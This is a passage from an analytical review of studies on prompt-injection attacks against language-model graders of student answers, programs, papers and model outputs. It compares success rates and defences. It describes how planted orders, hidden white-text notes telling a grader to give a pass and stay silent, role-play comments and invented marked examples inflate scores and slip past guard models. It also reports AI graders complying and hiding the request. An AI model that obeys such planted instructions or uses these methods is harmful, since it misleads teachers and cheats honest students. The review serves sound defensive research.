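The VFR depends on the accuracy of the verifier, which is also a language model. Roy and colleagues compared its labels with the majority opinion of three human annotators, which agreed with 72.7% of the exploits it reported (its *precision*). The criteria that Roy and colleagues derived from human preferences had an average VFR of 46.4%. If the same precision applies to them, the annotators would confirm a rate of about 34%, plus any exploits the verifier missed. Roy and colleagues describe the VFR as a lower limit because a stronger attacker might find more exploits, but the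 verifier's false alarms could make it too high.

It is not entirely clear what the verifier saw. According to the main description, it saw neither the attack strategy nor the judge's score, which is sensible because either could influence its decision. An appendix instead says that it did not see the rubric the attacker had targeted. Without the rubric, a verifier could tell that a response contained false claims but could hardly decide whether the response violated the purpose of the targeted criterion. A verifier for a grader would need the rubric and the question, and preferably a reference answer, but not the score.

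Roy and colleagues used the VFR to repair criteria. A language model proposed edits, such as a cap on the score or a list of things not to reward, and they kept an edit only if, on separate data, it lowered the VFR without making the judges less consistent. The average VFR fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between different judge models hardly changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

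Agreement between judges is reported separately because judges can agree and still be easy to fool. With one set of criteria from an earlier method, agreement was high, at 0.81, but the VFR was 69%. A vendor's evidence that its grader gives consistent marks therefore doesn't show that the grader resists manipulation.

### The cost of a defence to honest students

A defence can lower the success rate and still be a bad choice if it harms honest work. When the defence is a warning in the grading prompt, Li and colleagues grade ordinary answers with and without it and calculate the *average score difference* (ASD):

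ASD = (1/*N*) Σ |*d*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *d*ᵢ is the score of an honest answer with the defence in place. The vertical bars turn every change into a positive number, so a loss for one student can't cancel a gain for another. Random variation also adds to the ASD, so it helps to calculate it for two runs without the defence as well.

A small average change in scores can hide a serious error. The warnings changed scores by less than 1% on average in the experiments, but if one honest answer in 200 dropped from full marks to zero and the others stayed the same, the ASD would be only 0.5% of the scale. Such a drop is plausible because one of the warnings tells the grader to give the lowest score to any answer it classifies as purely an attack. A report on a defence should therefore include the largest individual losses as well as the average.

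A guard model rejects submissions instead of changing their scores, so Li and colleagues use different measures for it. *Precision* is the share of flagged submissions that really contain an attack, and *recall* is the share of attacks that the guard flags:

precision = attacks flagged / all submissions flagged

recall = attacks flagged / all attacks

They also report accuracy, the share of all submissions that the guard labels correctly, and F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

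F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. Many of Li and colleagues' guard tests appear to use equal numbers of attacked and honest answers, because one guard that detected no attacks was still right half the time. On hand-written orders, their best guard had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 93.9%. If the numbers were equal, it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If only 1% of submissions contained an attack, the same guard's precision would fall to about 72%. The share of honest work that a guard flags doesn't depend on the number of attackers, so it is more useful to a school than precision.

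Li and colleagues compare guards to warnings by giving each flagged submission its clean score and recalculating the ASR. This assumes that the school can recover that score perfectly, although in practice someone would have to remove the attack or mark the answer by hand. A guard that flagged every submission would therefore have a perfect ASR of zero, even though teachers would have to mark everything themselves.

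## Controlled experiments on graders of written answers

Li and colleagues had five graders mark the same student answers with and without an attack. On average, the attack raised the score 56.9% of the time, but this rate varied widely between graders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a higher score every time the attack was a hand-written order to do so, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, hardly ever did.

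The experiment used 30 questions, with 100 real student answers to each. The questions came from college classes on artificial intelligence, school essay tasks, and school lessons in chemistry and general science. The graders scored each answer from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. The general-science questions, which cover earth science and have a maximum of 4, most closely match the seasons quiz. The other three graders were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Every grader was prompted to reason before giving a score.

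### Results by grader and attack

The three attacks were the five hand-written orders, a text found by the PAIR search, and the 32 invented examples of generous marking. Each cell in the table gives the share of scores that rose, followed by the average change as a percentage of the scale. All figures are averages over the four subject areas.

| Grader | Hand-written orders | PAIR text | Invented examples |
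|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 77% (+23) | 28% (+2) | 65% (+10) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 88% (+43) | 49% (+15) | 60% (+24) |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5% (−2) | 2% (−4) | 47% (+14) |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 60% (+21) | 44% (+14) | 85% (+43) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 100% (+61) | 62% (+20) | 81% (+36) |
| **Average** | 66% (+29) | 37% (+9) | 68% (+25) |

Li and colleagues rank the invented examples as the strongest attack, but that ranking depends on the results for Claude. On the other four graders, the orders raised 81% of scores and the examples raised 73%. The orders also had the larger average gain across all five graders. The examples did better than the orders only on Claude and Qwen3-4B.

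On the earth-science questions, the orders raised Llama's scores by an average of 83% of the scale, so the average must have risen from less than one point out of 4 to more than three.

Failed attacks sometimes left the student with a lower score. With Claude as the grader, the orders lowered earth-science scores by 6.5% of the scale on average, and PAIR text lowered chemistry scores by 7.5%. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance, according to the researchers' *t*-tests. Claude may have penalised the attempt to cheat, or it may have read the added text as a confused part of the answer.

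Some apparent successes in the table are also probably noise. PAIR text raised 28% of GPT-5 mini's scores, but the average gain was only 2% of the scale and differed significantly from zero in just one subject area. Either the rises were tiny or falls nearly cancelled them out, and ordinary variation between runs would produce either pattern.

### Why PAIR did worse with only a score

Li and colleagues expected numerical scores to help PAIR. After reading the texts PAIR produced, they concluded that a score gives too little information about why an attempt failed.

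The search also had only 20 practice answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, one extra point on one answer raises the average by less than 2% of the scale. Random variation in the grader's scores can change the average just as much, so the program may keep a text that scored well by chance and discard a better one.

Another possible cause is that the search used Gemini 3 Flash as its practice grader, so the text may not work as well on the other four models. It worked well on Llama and almost never on Claude. But poor transfer can't explain why PAIR text succeeded less often than the hand-written orders on Gemini itself (49% compared with 88%), which makes the researchers' explanation more plausible. Showing the attacking model the grader's comments as well would have tested that explanation directly, but they report no such test.

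Testing with only an adapted PAIR program would make some graders look much safer than they are. GPT-5 mini raised its score for 28% of the answers containing text from PAIR, but for 77% of those containing a command that any student could write.

### Why invented examples worked on Claude

Claude's resistance to orders is consistent with earlier chatbot studies, and Li and colleagues attribute it to strong safety training. Such training teaches a model to recognise and refuse requests to abandon its task. The invented examples contain no such request. They look like the marked samples that teachers supply, and a grader is supposed to adjust its standard to match those samples. The attack exploits this useful behaviour, so a model can't simply learn to stop doing it.

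This method is based on many-shot jailbreaking, a chatbot attack that needs examples of forbidden behaviour, which a safety-trained model has at least some chance of recognising. Giving a high mark, by contrast, is part of a grader's normal work, so the attack may be easier to carry out on graders than on chatbots. Li and colleagues did not compare the two.

The attack's success varied by task. It raised 72% of Claude's essay scores, 53% of its scores on the artificial intelligence questions and 44% on the earth science questions. In chemistry it raised only 20%, and the average gain was small enough to be due to chance.

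### Warnings and guard models

Li and colleagues tested two defences that leave the grading model unchanged. One is a warning in the grading prompt, which they wrote in four versions. The first marks where the student's answer begins and ends and labels everything inside it as untrusted. The second lists common tricks for the grader to ignore, the third repeats that only the official rubric counts, and the fourth combines all three.

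The other defence is a guard model. The best overall was PIGuard, a detector built specifically for prompt injection. The table gives success rates averaged over the five graders. In the PIGuard column, every rejected submission receives its clean score.

| Attack | No defence | Warning in the prompt | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written orders** | 66% | 46% | 8% |
| **PAIR text** | 37% | 22% | 8% |
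| **Invented examples** | 68% | 65% | 18% |

The warnings gave some protection against orders and almost none against invented examples. Li and colleagues describe a noticeable decrease for both, but the drop of three percentage points for invented examples is hard to distinguish from no effect. With GPT-5 mini, the examples' success rate rose from 65% to 73%. The researchers say that some warnings described all three attacks, but their summary of the listed tricks includes false scores, false rubrics and changes of role, and not invented marked examples.

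PIGuard caught 94% of the orders, 88% of the PAIR texts and 78% of the invented examples. It detected almost every order in the three sets of shorter answers, but only about three-quarters of the orders in essays. An order may be harder to detect when it follows several hundred words of ordinary writing. Among the invented examples, PIGuard did worst on those in earth science, missing about half.

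A second guard, OSS-Guard, judges submissions against a written policy. It caught 96% of the orders but only 6.5% of the PAIR texts and 3.3% of the invented examples. Changing the policy did not fix this. In one set of tests on the artificial-intelligence questions, one policy caught every order but only 4% of the PAIR texts, while another caught 28% of the PAIR texts but only 6% of the orders.

In nearly every test, Llama Guard, a model that screens chatbot conversations for harmful content, flagged none of the attacks. A vendor's advertised safety filter may therefore offer no protection against mark inflation. Injection detectors such as PIGuard work much better, but mainly on attacks that resemble the injections in their training data. Invented examples contain no command to recognise, so they get past these detectors for much the same reason they get past Claude.

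Even the 18% in the table may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Li and colleagues call their attacks relatively simple, and they report no test in which the attacker rewrites a text until the guard accepts it.

### Instructions planted in full-length papers

Wanjura and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, got far more reassuring results with some of the most capable models of early 2026. The models graded 72 student papers from four subjects and 72 much longer research papers from SSRN, an online archive. They gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five criteria (purpose, structure, evidence, analysis and writing), for a maximum of 10. The prompt steered scores towards the middle of the scale so that an attack had room to raise them.

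Each attack was an instruction to award full marks. The short version was a single sentence, and the long version was a paragraph stating that it overrode all other instructions. The researchers placed each version at the beginning, middle or end of a paper. With the unaltered paper, this made seven conditions. Each grader marked each paper ten times under every condition, which came to 10,080 gradings. The four graders were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 in two settings, so the study included about 40,000 gradings in total.

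On these frontier models, the attacks raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Wanjura and colleagues consider this negligible for most grading. On GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the average rise was nearly 20 percentage points.

Gemini 3 Pro was a serious exception to the average for frontier models. The long instruction raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points when planted at the beginning or middle of the longer papers, but had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was most vulnerable at the end. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on scientific papers and also found the end to be the most effective position. A tester therefore can't assume that the best position for one model is the best for another, even one from the same company.

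The longer instruction had more than twice the effect of the short one on the frontier models and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The two instructions differ in length, tone and detail, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the larger effect. According to the abstract of *Prompting Science Report 5*, GPT-5.2 was slightly more susceptible with reasoning switched on.

The averages also don't show whether a few papers gained several points each, which would matter a great deal in a competition.

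The graders mentioned the attack in only 1.4% of the frontier trials. More resistant graders did not always mention it more often. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed its scores but mentioned the attack in 0.1% of trials, while the more vulnerable Gemini 3 Pro mentioned it in almost 3%. The models mentioned the short instruction in 2.3% of trials and the long one in 0.6%. The long version ended by telling the grader not to mention it, so some graders may have followed that request without raising the score. The graders also mentioned instructions in the middle of a paper more often (4.1%) than those at either end (0.1%).

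The models may still have detected the other attacks, since a grader can ignore an odd sentence without commenting on it.

### Small open models and two kinds of added text

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested seven open models of a size a school might run on its own computers. They compared a short role-play instruction with strings found by GCG, the gradient-based search. Their success rate is the share of replies that contain the verdict the attacker wanted, which the table averages over five sets of questions.

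| Grader | GCG string | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 4% | 3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 13% | 66% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct** | 6% | 99% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 21% | 36% |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct** | 40% | 43% |
| **DeepSeek-7B-Chat** | 29% | 40% |
| **InternLM2.5-7B-Chat** | 20% | 27% |

On average, role-play succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 19%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct account for most of that difference. Without them, the averages are 30% and 23%, so the study's general conclusion that role-play works better is much less secure for other models.

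The three Qwen rows suggest that role-play works better on models trained to follow instructions. An "Instruct" model is one that its developer has trained further for this purpose. The 7B model without this training gave the desired verdict only 3% of the time, while the 7B-Instruct version did so 66% of the time and the larger Instruct model almost always. Li, Zhou and colleagues also attribute the difference to the Instruct models' greater willingness to comply with role-play. A model that can follow a teacher's rubric seems to be more ready to follow a student's instructions too. But the 3% may overstate the first model's resistance, because a model that often fails to give a clear verdict would also score low.

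The results for Mistral give another reason to doubt the measure. On Chinese university entrance questions, the GCG string succeeded 33% of the time and role-play 32%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, both succeeded 39% of the time. Two such different attacks would be unlikely to have such similar success rates if they were causing all the verdicts counted as successes. A simpler explanation is that Mistral often gives the wrong verdict without any attack, and the formula counts those errors as successes.

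A student would also have trouble reproducing the role-play results. With Llama and the university entrance questions, the role-play instruction succeeded 49% of the time when placed at the end of the grading prompt, but 30% of the time when placed directly after the student's answer, where a student can write. The main results for Llama match the 49% figure, so they appear to describe an attacker with more access than a student has.

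Language models wrote most of the answers. Four of the five sets contained only questions and solutions, so the researchers had 42 models write answers for them. On SciEntsBank, the one set with real student answers, both attacks had their lowest average success rates, 38% for role-play and 15% for GCG. The study gives good evidence that some small open models will follow a planted role, but weaker evidence about how much a student could gain by planting one.

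### A real exam question and six chatbots

Many teachers will grade with an ordinary chatbot instead of a dedicated grading system. Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When AI Is Fooled*, using 32 student answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University. For the exam question, students analysed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of a chain of wellness centres. The chatbots received the marking criteria and a sample answer, then marked each answer from 0 to 12, where 4 was a pass and 9 or more was excellent.

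The attack was a note that a student could hide in white text. It named the student, requested at least a pass or at least a 9, and told the chatbot to give reasons that matched the score and not to mention the note. The researchers added these details after chatbots responded to early versions with contradictory comments or revealed the request. The six chatbots were the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot available to ordinary users in August 2025.

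When the teacher submitted each answer in a separate session, the attack reached its target every time on all six chatbots. Asking for a pass raised scores by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the chatbot, and asking for an excellent mark raised them by 3.8 to 5.6 points. These averages partly reflect what the attacker asked for. In Milani and colleagues' Copilot examples, a failing answer that scored 3 without the attack received exactly 4 when the attacker asked for a pass and exactly 9 when the attacker asked for an excellent mark. A student who asks for a pass gains less but is less likely to arouse suspicion.

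When the teacher uploaded the whole class's answers at once, the request for an excellent mark succeeded only 9% to 63% of the time, and the average rise fell to between 0.4 and 2 points. Marking in a batch therefore reduced the distortion for the attacked answer, although Milani and colleagues write that it amplifies the distortion. The note may have had less influence among many other answers. The chatbots also marked more generously in batches without an attack, which left less room for scores to rise. Four of them failed nobody, so the researchers couldn't test whether the note would turn a fail into a pass.

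Marking answers in batches made the written comments less reliable. The research team rated how well each comment matched its score on a scale from 1 to 5. For Copilot, the match was nearly perfect when it marked an attacked answer alone, but fell to 1 when it marked attacked batches. Comments did not always match the scores when answers were marked separately. DeepSeek gave one answer the requested 9 while describing it as critically underdeveloped and full of language errors. That comment would give a teacher good reason to check the mark, but a teacher who copied only the scores into a gradebook would miss it.

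The perfect success rate comes from one question in one course and from a note that the researchers had already refined through trial and error. The number of attacked answers is also unclear. According to one description, the researchers attacked every suitable answer, but in their printed procedure they picked one at random for each starting grade. The result is strong evidence that a rehearsed attack could work on popular chatbots in 2025, but it is a poor guide to how often a student's first attempt would succeed.

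*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a similar test on national school-leaving essays, with gains between these extremes. One planted instruction raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, or 24% of the scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The researchers deliberately used a simple grading prompt with no protection, so the test shows the danger of leaving protection out but not how much a warning would help.

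### Why the first two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues report that 56.9% of scores rose and call graders highly vulnerable, whereas Wanjura and colleagues report an average rise of 2.6 percentage points and call frontier models largely resistant. The contrast is partly due to these different measures. Averaging the score improvements in the first study gives about 21% of the scale, which is very close to the result for GPT-4o mini in the second study but still about eight times the result for the frontier models.

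The scales can't explain a difference of that size. The Wharton prompt kept scores near the middle, so even a grader that always obeyed could raise them by only about 50% of the scale. The earth-science answers in the other study started near zero and could rise by more than 80% of the scale. The extra room would make the same level of obedience look larger in the earth-science study, but less than twice as large.

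The choice of models explains much more. No model appears in both studies. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are cheaper relatives of the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro models that Wanjura and colleagues tested, and the two open models in the first study are smaller still. Both studies found large effects on small models. The results for Claude were also similar when the attack was an order. Sonnet 4.6 lowered its scores slightly on average, and Opus 4.5 hardly changed them.

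The attacks also differed. Wanjura and colleagues used only plain instructions, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. The invented examples support this warning, at least for Sonnet 4.6. They raised its scores by 14% of the scale, even though it resisted plain instructions as well as any frontier model in the Wharton study. That study's reassuring result for simple commands should therefore not be extended to students who plant false evidence of how to mark.

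The length of the work might also matter, because an order can be longer than a short science answer but is a tiny part of a research paper. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the longer papers, so length is not a reliable protection. Neither team ran the other's attacks on its own models, so nobody knows exactly how much each difference contributes. The most informative next test would be to give the 32 invented examples to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. If their scores rose as Sonnet's did, the attack would explain most of the disagreement; otherwise, the choice of models would.

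### Tests of newer models

Few tests cover graders built on later models. The developer mpt.solutions ran a small trial of its own quiz grader, in which Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all twelve attacks, even without a warning in the prompt. Twelve attempts are too few to establish a low success rate, because an attack that worked 20% of the time would still fail all twelve times in about 7% of such trials. The attacks included orders, pleas and restated rubrics, but not the long series of invented examples that had worked on Sonnet 4.6.

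In a test outside grading, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers planted instructions in documents that language models used to write compliance records. Claude Sonnet 5 never followed plain orders to override its task, but the average success rate over all types of attack was 10.7%, so some less direct attacks succeeded. Sonnet 4.6 similarly ignored commands when grading but changed its marks after reading invented examples. These studies did not test whether Sonnet 5 would do the same as a grader.

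## Controlled experiments on graders of code, papers and model outputs

A teacher who doubts the grade for a student's program can run the program to see whether it works, which isn't possible with an essay or a research paper. But the main attack tests on code graders used language models that only read the program, so the results describe grading without running the code.

### Jailbreaks planted in student programs

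For *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo and colleagues selected incorrect programs from about 25,000 student programs in four academic collections. Six models graded them out of 100, with 60 marks for correct results, 30 for efficient use of time and memory, and 10 for format.

Role-play, in which a planted comment casts the grader as a lenient teacher, succeeded on 58% of programs with a small version of Google's Gemma 3 and on 91% to 98% with the other five models. Marks under this attack averaged 51 points above the true mark. An order disguised as part of a research project worked about as often on two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini (97%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (81%), but only 13% to 39% of the time on the four open models.

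These two attacks account for almost all the inflation. Marks under the other 15 averaged about one point below the true mark. Those 15 still have success rates of 12% to 37%, but ordinary overmarking may explain much of that, because the study compares scores under attack with human marks instead of with scores without an attack.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The paper announces more than twenty attacks but reports results for 17. The text gives an average success rate of 66% on Llama 3.1, but the 17 rates in the results table average 40%. With the table's figure, the averages for the six models range from 24% to 40% instead of 24% to 66%. One severity value has a minus sign although both numbers used to calculate it are positive.

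Each success rate also seems to come from far fewer than 25,000 programs, because nearly all the rates are exact multiples of 1/122 (97.54%, for example, is 119 out of 122). If each combination of model and attack used about 122 programs, a success rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With that margin, the many attacks with average rates between 21% and 27% can't be ranked reliably, but role-play is far enough ahead to be ranked first.

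### A second test with clean scores

*The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful when it raises the score by more than 15% of the total marks over what the same grader gives without the attack.

Like the comments in the first study, the planted text is visible to the language model but makes no difference to the compiler, the software that turns source code into something a computer can run. Sahoo and colleagues write the places where an attacker can hide such text as

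*S* = *V*(model) \ *V*(compiler)

*V* is the information each reader takes from the program, and the backslash means "in the first but not the second". *S* contains comments, text inside code that never runs, and variable names, which a compiler treats as arbitrary labels. The researchers require every attacked program to compile and to give the same output as the original for every input, so any change in the score comes from text that doesn't affect what the program does.

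They built 25,000 attacked programs in Python, C, C++ and Java but calculated the success rates from samples of 650 programs for the larger models and 2,500 for the lighter ones. The table gives the average over the four languages. The last column covers all the attacks, including role-play.

| Grader | Role-play | All attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 97% | 39% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 96% | 36% |
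| **Gemma 3 27B** | 92% | 44% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 89% | 24% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 84% | 60% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 78% | 39% |
| **GPT-5** | 72% | – |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 32% | 24% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 30% | 25% |

The abstract's failure rate of more than 95% therefore applies to one attack on two models. The table gives no separate average for GPT-5 because its published figures for role-play and for all attacks are identical in every language. GPT-5 was probably tested only with the role-play attack.

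Role-play is still the strongest attack with the better baseline, so leniency does not explain its earlier success. But the same lead author ran both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

The results give little support to the claim behind the paper's title, that models become worse graders as they become better at following instructions. The most vulnerable model, Llama 3.1 8B, is the second smallest of the six whose sizes are public, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B is one of the two most resistant. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 mini resists because it can't follow complicated planted instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on written answers, where simple orders raised 77% of its scores.

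The figures for GPT-5 mini suggest a different explanation, that its scores may shift simply because a program contains extra text. Role-play beat the model's average for all attacks by only four percentage points, so the content of the planted text hardly mattered. A harmless comment of the same length would have tested this explanation. Few of the changes in GPT-5 mini's scores seem to have turned a fail into a pass, since the study's severity index, which adds a penalty when that happens, was only 0.6 for GPT-5 mini under role-play, compared with 51 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

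GPT-5 was most vulnerable in C++, where role-play succeeded on 91% of programs, compared with 62% in Python. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to the long comment blocks that C++ allows, but C and Java allow the same kind of comment and had rates of 73% and 60%. The C++ programs may have had lower clean scores, which left more room for an increase, or they may have come from different courses.

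The paper also says that the worst graders often gave full marks to code that fails to compile. This claim contradicts the paper's rule that every attacked program must compile. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these models gave high marks to programs with wrong results.

### What unit tests protect

A *unit test* runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. One example in *How to Trick Your AI TA* is a function that should return the average of a list of numbers but returns the largest number. Given 2, 4 and 9, it returns 9 instead of 5, so the test fails regardless of any comments in the code.

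Tests check only the inputs the teacher chose. If the only test used the list 5, 5, 5, the same function would pass, because the average and the largest number are both 5. A student who knows the tests can also write a program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers. Good tests are varied, and the student doesn't see all of them in advance.

With the 100-mark rubric, tests could decide the 60 marks for correct results, and the model would judge only efficiency and format, worth 40 marks. A program that failed every test could then score at most 40, even if a planted comment fully controlled the model's marking. A program that passed half the tests could reach 70, so an attack could still lift mediocre work to a comfortable pass.

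The model also has to judge anything the tests can't measure, such as how much credit to give a program that doesn't run, how clear the code is and how well a written explanation describes the method. The need for these judgments is a common reason to use a language model.

How the system combines the two kinds of evidence also matters. If software writes "0 of 10 tests passed" into the grading prompt but the model sets the total, a planted role could still lead the model to disregard the result. The model cannot override the tests if the software calculates the marks for correctness itself and leaves only the remaining marks to the model.

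Both studies recommend a combination of this kind, but neither tested one. *The Compliance Paradox* suggests flagging a program when the test results and the model's grade differ by too much. *How to Trick Your AI TA* suggests a second program that recalculates the test results and limits how far the model can raise the score. It also suggests deleting comments before grading. That would stop many of the printed examples, but instructions could remain in variable names or unused code, and teachers could no longer grade the comments.

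### Hidden text in scientific papers

No test can establish that a scientific paper is original or important, so a reviewing model has to rely much more on judgment. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden text could change that judgment. They added tiny white text to the last page of each PDF, converted the file to plain text with software that kept the hidden words, and gave the result to 13 models.

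The full set of 200 documents consisted of 125 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected, 45 that it had accepted, and 30 conference templates, which contain formatting instructions but no research. The eight open models reviewed all 200, and the five commercial models reviewed 50, including 15 templates. Each model scored documents on seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total above 20 out of 35 counted as some form of acceptance. The prompt was strict and told the model to start by assuming that it would reject the paper.

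The 15 attacks fall into three classes:

- *Obfuscation* disguises the request with misspellings, odd symbols or passages in other languages.
- *Reframing* presents the review as another job, such as completing a template, repairing software or solving a puzzle.
- *Fabricated support* invents studies, endorsements or praise from earlier reviewers.

For each model, the next table shows the largest rise in acceptance rate under any attack, in percentage points, and the number of attacks that raised the rate by at least 20 points.

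| Reviewer | Largest rise | Attacks with a rise of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 22B** | 86 | 9 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 82 | 9 |
| **Falcon 3 10B** | 67 | 11 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | 48 | 11 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 47 | 3 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 39 | 5 |
| **Qwen3 30B** | 38 | 1 |
| **Tulu 3 8B** | 35 | 14 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 13 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 4 | 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 2 | 0 |
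| **GPT-5** | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 0 | 0 |

The abstract describes the 86% for Mistral Small as a rate of flipped decisions, but the results table gives it as a rise in the acceptance rate. If acceptance rose by 86 points, the model accepted at most 14% of the documents without an attack. It must have rejected some of the papers that ICLR accepted, so the strict prompt left many rejections for the attacks to reverse.

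Obfuscation produced the largest changes in score. One text full of deliberate misspellings raised scores by an average of 14 points out of 35 on Mistral Small and almost 13 on Gemma 3. In one printed case, Mistral Small gave a blank conference template 35 out of 35 and praised its experiments. The review lists eight scores of 5, which add up to 40, but reports the total of 35 specified in the hidden text. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to review the same document and identified it as a formatting guide.

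The hidden text might have worked just as well with correct spelling, because it also supplied a finished review in the format the model had to return. Sahoo and colleagues report no comparison with a correctly spelled version.

The effects of fabricated support varied. An invented study that praised the paper's data raised acceptance by 69 points on Gemma 3 and 61 on Mistral Small. A claim that earlier reviewers had unanimously admired the work lowered acceptance on Falcon 3 by 20 points. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that social persuasion often backfires. This is true of the claims about popularity and official approval, but not of the fake study.

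Tulu 3's figures look suspicious because eleven quite different attacks all raised its acceptance rate by exactly 35.35 points. Either the model gives the same standard review whenever a document contains extra text, or there was a processing error. A control with harmless hidden text would again have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Commercial models resisted the attacks much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise of 13 points amounts to about six papers, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rise of 2 points amounts to one. Sahoo and colleagues describe GPT-5 mini as clearly weaker than GPT-5, but the two gains they cite are only 1.84 and 1.60 points out of 35, and no attack raised GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate.

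The study combines its results in a *Weighted Adversarial Vulnerability Score* (WAVS):

WAVS = 0.2 × *inflation* + 0.4 × *flip* + 0.4 × *risk*

Inflation is the rise in score divided by 35, with falls counted as zero. The flip value is 0.9 when a rejection becomes an acceptance and smaller for lesser changes. Risk is the score after the attack divided by 35, times a weight of 1 for a template, 0.6 for a rejected paper and 0.1 for an accepted one.

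Suppose an attack raises a rejected paper's score from 14 to 21. The inflation is 0.2, the flip value is 0.9 and the risk is 0.36, so the WAVS is 0.544. If the attack leaves the score at 14, the inflation and flip value are zero, but the risk is still 0.24 and the WAVS is 0.096. The WAVS therefore counts some of a reviewer's ordinary leniency as vulnerability to attack. The changes in acceptance are easier to interpret.

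### Judges that score or compare model outputs

When one language model judges the answers of others, a developer who wants a higher ranking has a reason to cheat. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a test framework with 15 attacks and eight defences. One of the attacks is the search that Raina and colleagues used in 2024 to find their short universal phrases.

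RobustJudge uses eight tasks, including translation, summarising, programming and mathematics. Each question has a reference answer and a deliberately poor one, which people checked. The attacker alters the poor answer, and a judge then either scores it from 1 to 10 or chooses between it and the reference answer.

When the judge gives a score, Li, Xu and colleagues subtract any real change in the quality of the answer:

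*corrected gain* = 0.1 × (*s*′ − *s*) − (*q*′ − *q*)

Here *s* and *s*′ are the judge's scores before and after the attack, and *q* and *q*′ are quality ratings from 0 to 1 produced by separate software. For translation, the software measures how close the answer's meaning is to the reference's. This resembles the correction for rewritten answers, except that software replaces the expert.

The success rate is less convincing, because it counts any corrected gain above zero. Suppose the judge gives a poor translation a 3 both with and without the attack. The planted text is irrelevant to the translation, so the quality rating falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The corrected gain is then 0.05, and the attack counts as a success even though the judge's score did not change. This may help explain why GPT-5 has a success rate of 83% but an average corrected gain of only 0.12, or about one point out of 10.

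The strongest attack on translation judges combined several hand-written tricks, including an instruction to ignore the context and a forged reply. It succeeded 95% of the time when judges gave scores. When judges chose between two answers, they failed to pick the reference 51% of the time. But a judge that always picked the first answer would fail 50% of the time without any attack, because the test shows each pair in both orders. Al Masoud and colleagues list a preference for one position among the known weaknesses of language-model judges. The 51% rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same judges' results on unattacked pairs.

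Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the failure rate was 62% to 74% for summarising text, summarising code and writing code, and 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that superficial tricks work less well when an answer is either right or wrong. The failure rate also varied greatly between judges. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B failed 7% of the time and Mistral-7B 60%.

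Adding more competing answers also seemed to help. The attacked answer won less often when the judge chose the best of up to ten answers instead of two. Some of that drop is due to chance, because a judge picking at random would choose the attacked answer 50% of the time with two answers and 10% of the time with ten.

Training a model specifically for judging gave no clear protection against attacks, which succeeded about 75% of the time on both specially trained and general open models. The lowest average success rate was 62%, against the specialist JudgeLM-13B, while the average against the large general model GPT-OSS-120B was 92%.

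The evidence for the successful attack on Alibaba's PAI-Judge, which combined searched text with a long irrelevant passage, comes from a single answer. On the more advanced version of the service, the overall score fell to about 1 out of 10 at two lengths of the added passage and reached about 8 at another. An attacker would need many tries to find a length that works.

### The wording of the prompt

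The prompt template can matter as much as the model. The table below shows how often four judges failed to choose the better translation when the poor one contained a forged reply. Three of the templates were already in common use, and Li, Xu and colleagues created the fourth to resist attacks.

| Template | OpenChat 3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vanilla** | 13% | 5% | 38% | 7% |
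| **Arena-Hard** | 3% | 39% | 96% | 0% |
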